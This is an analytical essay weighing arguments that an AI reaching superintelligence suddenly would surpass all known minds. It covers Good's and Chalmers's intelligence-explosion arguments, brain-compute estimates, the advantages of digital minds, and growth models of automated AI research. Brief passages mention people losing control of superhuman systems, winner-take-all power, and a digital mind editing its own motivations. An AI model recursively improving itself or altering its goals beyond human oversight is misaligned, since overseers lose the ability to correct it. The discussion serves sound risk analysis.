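# Why a sudden superintelligence might become the most intelligent entity in the known universe: arguments and counterarguments

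## What the claim says and which minds it compares

Human beings are the most intelligent entities known, in the sense that nobody has so far found evidence of a more intelligent mind. If an AI system clearly surpassed every human being and every other AI system, it would immediately become the most intelligent entity known, whether its lead was small or large. A greater intelligence may still already exist undiscovered.

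Writers on AI risk care which entity is the most intelligent because they think intelligence gave humans their power. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its name with his later book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) attributes humanity's dominant position on Earth to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth.

### Three claims of very different size

Talk of "the most intelligent entity in the universe" runs together three claims that need very different amounts of support.

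The *claim about known minds* is that the system is more intelligent than every mind we have evidence of, which today means every individual human and every other AI system.

The *claim about Earth as a whole* is that the system surpasses humanity and all other AI systems working together. This is a much higher bar, because humanity routinely does things no single person could, such as designing and building an airliner from raw ore. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) set nearly the same bar when they define an intelligence explosion as ending in systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole". Their definition leaves out other AI systems, which could be stronger competitors than humanity.

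The *claim about all minds* is that the system surpasses every mind that exists in the observable universe, known to us or not.

Anyone who accepts the claim about Earth should also accept the claim about known minds, because a group that works together well can always defer to its ablest member. The claim about all minds implies the claim about known minds. Whether it also implies the claim about Earth depends on whether a whole civilization counts as a mind, which is partly a matter of definition.

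The usual definition of superintelligence, from Bostrom's 2014 book, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This excludes a chess program, which excels in only one domain, and a system that is only slightly better than humans. But because the comparison is with humans, a machine could be a superintelligence and fall short of humanity as a whole. Bostrom's account of how a system would advance allows for this. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of one of his chapters, describes a system that passes the human level, then a "crossover" beyond which it does most of the work of improving itself, then the level of all human civilization, and only after that reaches "strong superintelligence".

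*Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, summarizes the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguishes. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects working as one system. It does best on tasks that split into parallel parts, and adding members or organizing them better can improve it. A *quality superintelligence* thinks better than a human mind and can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice can't do at all, just as humans can do things that no other animal can. The forms differ in what they can do directly, though Bostrom thinks each could eventually lead to the others.

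Whether a machine counts as the most intelligent entity depends partly on the form its superintelligence takes. If a machine thought exactly like a competent engineer but a thousand times faster, Bostrom would call it a speed superintelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats speed and intelligence as independent, so by his measure the machine is no more intelligent than the engineer. The collective form is hard to judge for a different reason, which is that humanity is already a large number of intellects working together. A million cooperating human-level machines might easily outperform any one person yet still fall short of the rest of the world combined.

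People usually use orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, to describe how far a machine might surpass us. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) reports that most of the idea's advocates envision a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. There is no agreed unit of intelligence, but engineers can count computation, usually in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers written with a decimal point. A computer that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is three orders of magnitude, or a thousand times, faster than one that performs 10¹². But a thousand times the computation doesn't necessarily mean a thousand times the intelligence. Thorstad points out that the best circuits of 2022 had about 33 million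 times as many transistors as those of 1972, and hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

### Good's argument

The idea that machines might pass us and keep going is about as old as the electronic computer. In a 1951 text that Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists in a timeline of early arguments, Alan Turing thought that machines, once they could think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good described a particular mechanism in 1959, and gave it the form that everyone now quotes in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His argument goes roughly like this:

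1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better designers in their turn, and the process repeats.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind, and people need never make another invention.

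Good did not mean this as a reason to hold back. His paper opens by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Step 4 is only implicit in Good's wording, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out, and most of the argument's problems are in that step. If we accept Good's definition, steps 1 to 3 are hard to fault, but they leave open how much better each new machine would be and how long each round would take. The general name for this loop, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems with or without human help, is *recursive self-improvement*. The loop might produce an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in machine intelligence driven by machines that design better machines. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also allows for a loop that only multiplies the speed of progress by some factor, and for one whose gains soon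 taper off.

Step 1, on the other hand, is stronger than it needs to be. A machine that was better than people at designing AI could start the loop even if it were bad at diplomacy. Chalmers notes that in principle the starting system could be well below the human level overall, as long as it could produce a significantly more intelligent successor.

### What "sudden" means, and why it matters

Good's five steps don't include a timetable. Here, a superintelligence is sudden if it arrives within days to months of the first human-level system, and gradual if it takes years or decades. Bostrom's book defines a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes to days, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a slow one as lasting decades or centuries. "Sudden" therefore includes his fast takeoffs and the shorter of his moderate ones. His 2009 essay describes an intelligence explosion that takes place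 in "weeks, hours".

Chalmers allows much more time. He defines "soon after" as within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable, so one can accept every step of his argument without expecting anything sudden. He does insist on some time limit. The economist Robin Hanson had objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would produce arbitrarily large gains in intelligence anyway. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) calculates that a rise of three IQ points per decade would add 90 points in three centuries, far less than the gap between a human and a mouse.

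Thorstad calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. In a model of Bostrom's where the growth rate itself keeps rising, it takes just under eighteen months. So if a sudden climb requires a thousandfold increase, even growth that heads towards infinity only just counts as sudden, though a smaller gain would come sooner.

Recent writers often define the intelligence explosion by its pace. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) defines it as years of advances happening in months or less. An explosion in this sense could stop well short of superintelligence. Five years of progress made in five months produces the same capabilities as five years at the usual pace, and how advanced those are depends on the starting point.

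A sudden climb raises catastrophic risk because everyone else keeps moving at the old speed. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, technical safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand and respond might fall behind. Rivals fall behind as well. Suppose a competitor trails the leading laboratory by three months, and the leader's research suddenly runs twelve times faster. By the time the competitor reaches the point where the leader sped up, the leader has made progress that would have taken three years at the old rate. These numbers are only an illustration, and they assume the leader can keep up the pace. A gap that hardly mattered before might now decide who holds power, which is why a winner-take-all outcome is more likely, according to the paper. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* adds that people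 could lose control of superhuman systems and that the checks on power within and between states could erode. If the same climb took thirty years, regulators and competitors would at least have a chance to react to each stage before the next.

### Four premises, and Chalmers's version of them

The argument that a sudden superintelligence would stand above other minds has four premises:

1. There is room above the human level.
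2. There is a fast route into that room.
3. No limit stops the climb early.
4. No rival stands as high.

Good's argument is mostly about how machines would become superintelligent. Chalmers's argument is broader. Chalmers writes "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI (equivalence), that if there is AI there will soon be AI+ (extension), and that if there is AI+ there will soon be AI++ (amplification). All three hold only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps designers from building intelligent systems they have the capacity to build, such as a war, an energy shortage, or a decision to stop. Chalmers thinks unwillingness or deliberate prevention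 is the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

He supports equivalence by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight. His case for extension is that engineers can usually improve a method once it works. Ordinary reproduction is one exception, since it creates human-level intelligence very reliably but nobody knows how to make it produce greater intelligence. Machine learning seems easier to improve, because people can refine the learning algorithm or extend the training.

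Amplification depends on what Chalmers calls a *proportionality thesis*, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose that people build a machine 10% more intelligent than the best of them, and that each machine then builds a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After *n* generations the level is 1.1ⁿ times the human one, so it passes a hundred times the human level at the 49th generation. Chalmers also considers how the thesis might fail, with gains that shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. In that case the level never gets more than about 21% above the human one, however many generations follow. (Both calculations assume a scale on which "10% more intelligent" means something, which many people doubt.) Either sequence would produce the most intelligent entity known, but only the first would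 get anywhere near AI++.

Chalmers supports the thesis mainly by comparing Turing with an average person, arguing that a relatively small difference in design capacity seems to have made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, and that it can't show that gains continue through a long series of improvements. He adds that the comparison confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both objections seem right. They leave the thesis without much support but don't show that it is false.

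Chalmers writes "always," but his argument also works if the thesis holds only for some type of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. He can't establish by definition that it holds for that long. When the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit, Chalmers replied that he had stipulated a minimum gain per generation. He conceded that one could still question the premise that real systems would achieve it.

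Chalmers's argument, if it works, supplies the first three premises, with "fast" meaning decades. It contains nothing corresponding to the fourth, because he measures AI++ against individual humans and never against a rival AI system or a civilization. How much that matters depends on the claim one wants to support:

| Claim | Room above humans | Fast route | No early limit | No rival as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
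| Known minds | Any clear margin will do | Only if the arrival is to be sudden | The limit must lie above the best human | One AI system must lead the others |
| Earth as a whole | Enough to exceed all people and machines combined | Probably, or the others keep up | The climb must pass that combined level | No coalition on Earth may match it |
| All minds | Enough to exceed the greatest mind anywhere | Speed on Earth does not help | The climb must pass that mind's level | No mind in the observable universe may match it |

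The fourth premise of the claim about known minds needs little further argument. If any AI systems surpass every human, one of them leads the rest, unless they are tied or are good at such different things that no ranking makes sense. The lead could be tiny, and it could change hands every few weeks. Because a small lead is enough, the claim also withstands objections that would defeat a more ambitious one. Thorstad argues against growth through several orders of magnitude, but he grants for the sake of argument that machines may meaningfully approach human intelligence. Even if he is right about that growth, a machine might still slightly surpass us.

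Speed starts to matter when the claim is about Earth as a whole. The rest of the world includes other laboratories, their AI systems and everyone who uses those systems. During a slow climb all of these improve too, so the leader has to improve faster than they do to surpass them.

How quickly a machine on Earth becomes superintelligent hardly matters to the claim about all minds. Nobody has evidence of minds elsewhere, but if there are any, some could have begun the same rise in intelligence a million years before us. Speed would then give a machine that took three months no advantage over one that took thirty years.

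## What machines have over brains

The premise that intelligence can exceed the human level rests largely on comparisons between brains and computers. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book listing ten advantages that digital minds should have over biological ones. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) starts from research on human experts and argues that much of what limits human intelligence comes from our bodies and has little to do with how useful more intelligence would be. But a machine can outperform a brain a millionfold on some measure without being more intelligent, so each advantage needs testing separately.

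### Speed

According to Bostrom's book, biological neurons operate at a peak rate of about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. Signals also travel faster in machines. Axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, conduct them at no more than about 120 metres a second, while light in optical fibre travels at roughly 200,000 kilometres a second. At 120 metres a second, a signal takes a little over a millisecond to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Light in fibre travels about 250 kilometres in that time, so a machine could in principle be spread across several cities and its parts could still exchange signals as quickly as the parts of a brain do.

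A machine with parts ten million times faster than neurons wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster than a person, because a brain makes up for its slow parts by using tens of billions of them at once. If one second of human thought takes 10¹⁵ operations, which is a plausible guess, a processor that did one operation per cycle would need 500,000 seconds, or nearly six days, to do the same thinking. AI chips get around this by doing tens of thousands of operations per cycle, much as the brain works in parallel.

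A faster machine mind needs more hardware. AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI risk, says that a computer could do the brain's computation in a millionth of the time with a million times the computing power. If the guess that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second is right, a mind a million times faster than ours would need 10²¹. Some steps also have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and adding chips doesn't shorten that wait.

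A better test of speed is to time a model and a person on the same task, requiring the same quality from both. The chatbots of 2025 and 2026 can write a 500-word page in well under a minute. Someone who types sixty words a minute needs more than eight minutes just to type that page, and usually far longer to compose it. If the machine's page is as good, the machine is tens or hundreds of times faster, which is a big advantage but far less than ten million. On longer jobs, a model may have to wait for programs to run or for a person to check its work, and time spent on failed attempts counts too.

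The *time horizon*, a common measure of AI progress, is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It doesn't measure how fast the system works. A system with a ten-hour time horizon can do jobs that take a skilled person ten hours, but it might take ten minutes or ten days to do them.

Machines can also work without rest, as AISafety.info points out. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a machine that runs continuously works about four times as many hours.

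### How much computation matches a brain

The guess of 10¹⁵ operations a second comes from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and considered four ways of estimating how many FLOP per second would be enough to do whatever a brain can do:

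- The *mechanistic method* asks what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. In a very simple version, one might assume 10¹⁴ synapses (the connections between neurons), one signal per synapse per second and ten FLOP per signal, which multiply to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.
- The *functional method* starts from a part of the brain whose job artificial systems can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain.
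- The *limit method* combines the brain's energy budget with the Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information, to get an upper bound.
- The *communication method* uses the rate at which information moves around inside the brain. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly.

He gives most weight to the mechanistic method and finds estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible. Overall he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is required at under 10%.

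How fast a machine could think depends heavily on where in this range the truth lies. Carlsmith compares his estimates with two machines of the time. The V100, a single Nvidia chip, performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and cost about $10,000. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ and cost about $1 billion. Dividing each machine's capacity by the brain's requirement shows how fast it would think, assuming that it had the right software and that only arithmetic held it up:

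| FLOP per second needed to match a brain | Speed of one V100 | Speed of Fugaku |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10 times human speed | 40,000 times human speed |
| 10¹⁵ | a tenth of human speed | 400 times human speed |
| 10¹⁷ | a thousandth of human speed | 4 times human speed |
| 10²¹ | a ten-millionth of human speed | 1/2,500 of human speed |

Carlsmith lists many weaknesses in his estimate. He calls his figures back-of-the-envelope calculations, says the field has no consensus, and notes that he was trained in philosophy, not neuroscience. He didn't try to consult a representative sample of experts, and he suspects the ones he consulted leaned towards lower numbers. It is also easier to show that some amount of computation is enough than to show that it is necessary, and the most efficient way to do what the brain does might not resemble the brain.

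Counting FLOP also leaves out other things a computer needs, such as memory and fast access to data. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation run by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich. Its connection strengths would have taken up 10,000 terabytes, more memory than Izhikevich had, so the program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Even when a computer has plenty of arithmetic capacity, most of it can sit idle until data arrives.

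Above all, the estimate assumes the right software, which Carlsmith says may be very hard to create, so it can't show that any existing computer is as intelligent as a person. But given the estimate, a lack of raw computation alone is unlikely to keep machines below the human level.

The brain still has a large advantage in energy, running on about 20 watts while a V100 draws up to 300. If the brain's work is worth 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it gets about 150 times as much computation out of each watt. If the right figure is 10¹³, the two are nearly level. Newer chips are more efficient than the V100, but running millions of fast machine minds will still take a great deal of electricity, and its cost limits how many can run and how fast. Energy use doesn't by itself limit how intelligent a single machine mind can be, because a data centre can draw megawatts.

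### Size and memory

Sotala lists several physical limits on human brains. The birth canal restricts their volume, and their high energy use limits how many brain cells the body can support. As the number of neurons grows, wiring takes up a larger share of the space, leaving less for computation. Nerve signals are slow, and the ion channels that produce them are somewhat unreliable. Birth doesn't limit a machine's size, and AISafety.info suggests that one could be as large as a warehouse. But a larger computer also has to move more data between its parts, so wiring would still be a problem.

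Brain size probably contributes to intelligence. Sotala notes that people with larger brains score somewhat higher on measures of general intelligence. But size is not enough on its own, since elephants and whales have brains several times as heavy as ours without being more intelligent.

The same problem comes up with *working memory*, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Sotala cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that people's mental simulations tend to involve no more than about three causes and six steps. Computer models can have tens of thousands of variables. A mind that could reason as flexibly as a person while keeping even a hundred factors in mind might understand things no human could.

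But Sotala warns that human working memory differs from a computer's memory. Adding memory chips to a computer simulating a human brain would not let the simulated person keep more in mind. Differences in working memory between people may come partly from how well they separate relevant from irrelevant information. If so, working memory would be closer to a software problem, and a bigger machine would need a better design to make use of its size.

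Computers also have exact memory. A saved file stays the same after ten years and a million readings, while human memories fade and change. This advantage is smaller than it looks, partly because people already keep exact records in notebooks, libraries and databases, though they are slow to consult them. A language model also doesn't store most of what it has learned as files. Its knowledge is spread across billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and it can misremember a date or a quotation much as a person would. For exact recall, it relies on searching documents, which people can search too.

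### Copying and shared learning

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* calls the ease and speed of exact reproduction one of software's most basic features, provided that there is hardware to run the copies. Training a surgeon, by contrast, takes more than a decade, and training a second one takes just as long.

The hardware to run many copies of a model would usually exist already, because training a model takes far more computation than using it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition system that needed about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and needs about 10¹⁰ to classify one picture, so the computation used to train it could classify about a billion pictures. The ratio would be different for a system that did a scientist's work, but AISafety.info also concludes that whoever trains a powerful model can immediately run huge numbers of copies of it.

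Copies could also learn from each other's experience. Sotala cites a forecasting tournament in which teams beat individuals with similar training by 0.05 to 0.10 points in the first year and 0.02 to 0.08 in the second, on a scale from 0 (perfect accuracy) to 2, where random guessing scores 0.5. Sotala thinks the teams probably gained less than they could have because each member had to read much of the same material and could share what they learned only as fast as they could write and read. A machine could send separate processes to investigate different parts of a question while a main process kept track of the whole, and every process could use what the others learned.

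AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows how much experience a machine can accumulate. It trained on about 4.9 million games, which would take a person over 1,300 years at ten games a day. Needing so many games can also count as a weakness, since human champions become very good after a tiny fraction of them. Sotala thinks future systems might learn from fewer examples than people need, but his evidence is mainly that some people learn much faster than others.

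The main problem with copies is that they make the same mistakes. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. Their majority vote is right about 98% of the time. But if 101 copies of a model with the same 60% accuracy all give the same answer, their majority vote is right only 60% of the time.

Real copies fall somewhere in between, because they can start from different information and their answers usually involve some randomness. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, averaging the estimates of *n* copies is as good as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. A million copies are therefore as good as about two independent ones if the correlation is 0.5, and about ten if it is 0.1.

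Copying is still useful when a job can be split into separate pieces. A million copies can check a million lines of code whether or not their errors are independent, though it is much less clear how far research can be divided this way. More copies soon stop helping when the job is to judge one hard question. Human institutions have an advantage on such questions, since people with different educations and different rivals to impress tend to make somewhat different mistakes.

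### Direct editing

People can't do much to change how their brains work. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that humans invented agriculture, science and computers but couldn't use the gains to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the basic algorithms their neural circuits run. An AI system might be able to make all three kinds of improvement to itself. In an earlier survey, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala notes that a digital mind could also design entirely new mental modules and modify its own motivations.

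Engineers may be able to change an AI without knowing which changes would improve it, just as neurosurgeons can operate on a brain without knowing which cut would make the patient better at mathematics. AISafety.info acknowledges that the inner workings of current AI systems are hard to interpret, but replies that some changes don't require understanding them. For example, engineers can adjust a training method and see whether the result is better without knowing what each weight does.

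Copying makes editing more useful. Someone can test a risky change on a copy and delete the copy if the change does harm, leaving the original intact, which nobody can do with a person. This makes trial and error much easier, though each trial may still be slow if it requires retraining a large model. How quickly such trials would produce large improvements depends on whether good changes become harder to find.

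### The argument from evolution

Most of these advantages concern speed or numbers. The main reason to think that a machine could also be qualitatively more intelligent comes from comparing the achievements of humans with those of other apes. Bostrom makes this comparison in a passage that AI Impacts reprints, writing that "minor changes in brain volume and wiring can have major consequences." Computing hardware allows much greater changes, so he expects greater consequences.

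Yudkowsky also argues that if each gain in intelligence needed ten times as much evolution as the one before, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and it didn't. He calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. Sotala reports two further points from Yudkowsky. The first is that the human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, so a steady gain in intelligence doesn't always need an exponential increase in hardware. The second is that better algorithms must also have played a part, because natural selection can change brain size quickly, and if size were all that mattered, the evolution from chimpanzees to humans would probably have taken much less time.

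The difference between what humans and chimpanzees have achieved exaggerates the difference between their individual brains. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people had neither farms nor writing. An engineer today can do more than a chimpanzee partly because of a better brain and partly because of thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. Perhaps the change in our brains mattered so much because it let us pass on knowledge through language, a step that a species takes only once. If so, a machine would inherit this ability from us but might not find another step of the same size. Also, only a species whose ancestors became intelligent can ask how hard it was, and this selection effect makes our own success poor evidence that such gains come easily.

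One can also argue the opposite from evolution. Natural selection has shaped nervous systems for over 500 million years and produced a human brain that runs on 20 watts and can learn a new word from a few examples. Engineers may find this design very hard to beat.

AISafety.info replies that evolution can't plan ahead, and that humans are just the first generally intelligent system that worked. It compares AI with airplanes and bulldozers, which surpass animals in speed and strength. The comparison supports a narrower conclusion than the article's. An airplane is faster than any bird, but it burns tonnes of fuel and can't repair its own wings, so engineers beat evolution at speed without matching the bird's overall design. A machine might likewise surpass human intelligence by using far more energy and data than we do, while still using both less efficiently than the brain does.

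Sotala's own reply is that it would be a strange coincidence if more intelligence stopped helping at exactly the level our biology allows. This is a good argument, but the two levels might be related, because selection should enlarge a brain only until the benefit of a little more intelligence no longer outweighs the need for extra food and the danger of harder births. We would then expect evolution to stop where it did, even if much greater intelligence were possible. Machines face different trade-offs, so their best stopping point could be much higher, though the argument doesn't establish how much higher.

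Sotala also looks for signs that the benefits level off near the top of the human range. He draws on a long-running American study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented young people. About 1% of the general population earn patents, compared with 3.8% of participants in the lowest quarter of the top 1% in ability, 7.5% of those in the highest quarter, and 19% of a group selected at a level of one in 10,000. By this measure, the benefits hadn't leveled off even at one in 10,000. Better schools and more encouragement for the most promising children may explain part of the difference, and the study covers only the human range of intelligence.

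### Faster, more numerous or better

Faster switching and tireless work would support a speed superintelligence. So would exact memory, mostly, because it gives a machine quicker access to records that people can also consult. Copying and shared learning would support a collective superintelligence. These advantages have the firmest evidence because they follow from how computers already work. They would let a machine do in a week what takes one person years, but only if it could do the work at all. For example, a thousand copies of a mediocre mathematician might still never find a proof that needs one very good idea.

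Only size and direct editing could support a quality superintelligence on their own, and only if someone finds designs that turn more hardware into better thinking. Faster signals would help by letting a very large mind work as a single mind. The main evidence that such designs exist is the step from apes to humans, which happened once and which nobody fully understands. The physicist David Deutsch denies that any mind could be of a higher kind than ours. If he is right, a machine could gain only more speed and memory.

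## How AI research done by AI could accelerate

AI systems that can do AI research could use these advantages to improve their successors, and this feedback loop is the most commonly proposed way for AI to quickly surpass the human level. Better AI gets more research done, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. Economists had already modeled these opposing effects in ordinary technology, and most recent writers on the intelligence explosion use their equations.

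### Slow, exponential and faster than exponential

Let A measure how good an AI system is (what scale could measure this is a hard question in itself), and let dA/dt be the rate at which A rises. A simple equation for a loop in which AI improves AI is

dA/dt = kA^s

The constant k sets the overall pace, and the *growth exponent* s sets how strongly the current level of A affects further progress. If s is 0, A rises by the same amount every year. If s is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of progress, and A grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If s is 2, doubling A makes progress four times as fast.

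The differences are easiest to see in how long each doubling takes. Every doubling has twice as far to go as the one before, and A moves 2^s times as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1−s) times as long as the last. If the first takes a year:

| s | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | twice as long as the last | 1,023 years |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 75 years |
| 1 | the same time | 10 years |
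| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years |
| 2 | half as long | just under 2 years |

When s is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite. For s = 2, the sum is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 years, so A passes every finite level before the second year ends. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone working on these models expects A to become infinite in reality. Something would break the pattern first. But if the ceiling is many orders of magnitude up, a curve that fits only briefly could still fit over an enormous range of ability.

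Human population growth once accelerated in this way. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) count five doublings from about 200 million people in the year 0, which took 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. They attribute the acceleration to a growing population supplying both more farmers and more ideas about how to farm. Growth has since slowed, and today's population of about eight billion is well short of a sixth doubling.

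Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Ord gives the example dA/dt = kA log A. This could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as their number grew, because they learn from one another's work. A might then go from 2 to 4 to 16 to 256 in equal intervals of time.

### Where the exponent comes from

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a toy model to show how a growing AI workforce can speed up research while each doubling in software efficiency takes more work than the last. One AI system writes one research paper a month. After two months, its two papers have doubled the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, two AIs need three months for the second, and four AIs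 need four and a half months for the third. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle.

Suppose the second doubling takes only 3 papers and the third 4.5. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, so any number of them fit into eight months. The boundary between the two cases is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

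The economist Charles Jones put the same two effects into an equation in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for wasted effort when many people work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.41 times as fast.
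- β (beta), which is above 0, describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find as A rises.

If the number of researchers stays constant, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so A grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones attributes steady technological progress to continued growth in the number of researchers.

Now let AI systems do all the research, and let A measure the efficiency of their software, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If C is the computing power available for running them, the amount of labour is

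L = CA

This product of computing power and software efficiency is a form of *effective compute*. Putting it into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

As long as C is constant, so is δC^λ, and it does the job that k did before. The growth exponent is therefore

s = 1 + λ − β

Better software enlarges the AI workforce, which adds λ to the exponent, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas subtracts β. Growth is faster than exponential when λ is greater than β. Extra chips would make every doubling come sooner, but they wouldn't change whether λ is greater than β, so a single large purchase of chips can't make slower-than-exponential growth become faster than exponential.

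Eth and Davidson express the same condition using the *returns to research*, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Suppose that research labour, L, grows at a steady rate. Software, A, can also grow steadily only if the extra researchers exactly make up for ideas getting harder to find, which happens when λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. A then grows λ/β times as fast as L, so r = λ/β. This ratio exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, which is also when s exceeds 1.

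One reason to prefer r is that people can estimate it before AI does any research, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of human research effort. Eth and Davidson's best guess, after allowing for a constant stock of chips, is about 0.5 to 2, which includes both outcomes. The estimate applies to AI researchers only if they run into the same difficulties as human researchers.

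The letter r causes some confusion in this literature because Ord uses it for the exponent s, while Eth and Davidson use it for a different quantity. Each quantity is above 1 exactly when the other is, but their values can differ widely. If λ is 1 and β is one third, Eth and Davidson's r is 3 and each doubling takes 63% as long as the last. If Ord's r is 3, each doubling takes 25% as long as the last.

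### A worked example

Suppose that λ is 1 and that the first doubling after AI takes over takes three months. With β = 0.7, s is 1.3 and r is about 1.4. With β = 1.3, s is 0.7 and r is about 0.8.

| Doubling | β = 0.7 | β = 1 | β = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 2nd | 2.4 months | 3 months | 3.7 months |
| 5th | 1.3 months | 3 months | 6.9 months |
| 10th | 2 weeks | 3 months | 19.5 months |
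| All ten | 14 months | 2.5 years | 7.6 years |

Ten doublings are a 1,024-fold improvement. In the first column, A improves that much in a little over a year and goes to infinity in the equation about two months later. In the last column, the same improvement takes more than six times as long. Someone living through either case would struggle at first to tell which it was, since after six months A has risen 4.8-fold in the first column and 3.5-fold in the last.

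The value of λ matters even when r stays the same, because r determines whether the loop accelerates but not how sharply, which depends on s. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.35, r is still about 1.4, but s drops to 1.15 and the ten doublings take almost 20 months.

A loop that doesn't accelerate could still be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson imagine that software doubles in one month when AI takes over and that r is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so all five make about a 30-fold improvement in a bit under a year. They think this is roughly as fast as the most advanced AI systems were improving in 2025, but the improvement would start from systems that can do everything an AI researcher does. The result depends a lot on the starting speed. They guess that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and that a workforce equivalent to millions of top researchers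 might immediately cut this to a month or two, before any acceleration.

Likewise, Ord notes that a loop which only made research ten times faster would still bring a decade of progress each year.

### Solomonoff's four years and Ord's reply

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, expected "extremely rapid technological growth" and looked ahead to machines with abilities well beyond those of one person. His model begins with the observation that computers were getting faster at an exponential rate. Suppose that a doubling takes two years and that AI systems take over the work of bringing it about. Once computers are twice as fast, the AI researchers running on them also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on:

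2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Computers become infinitely fast after four years, and almost all the doublings in speed happen near the end. The first doubling takes two years, and the tenth is complete about a day and a half before the four years are over.

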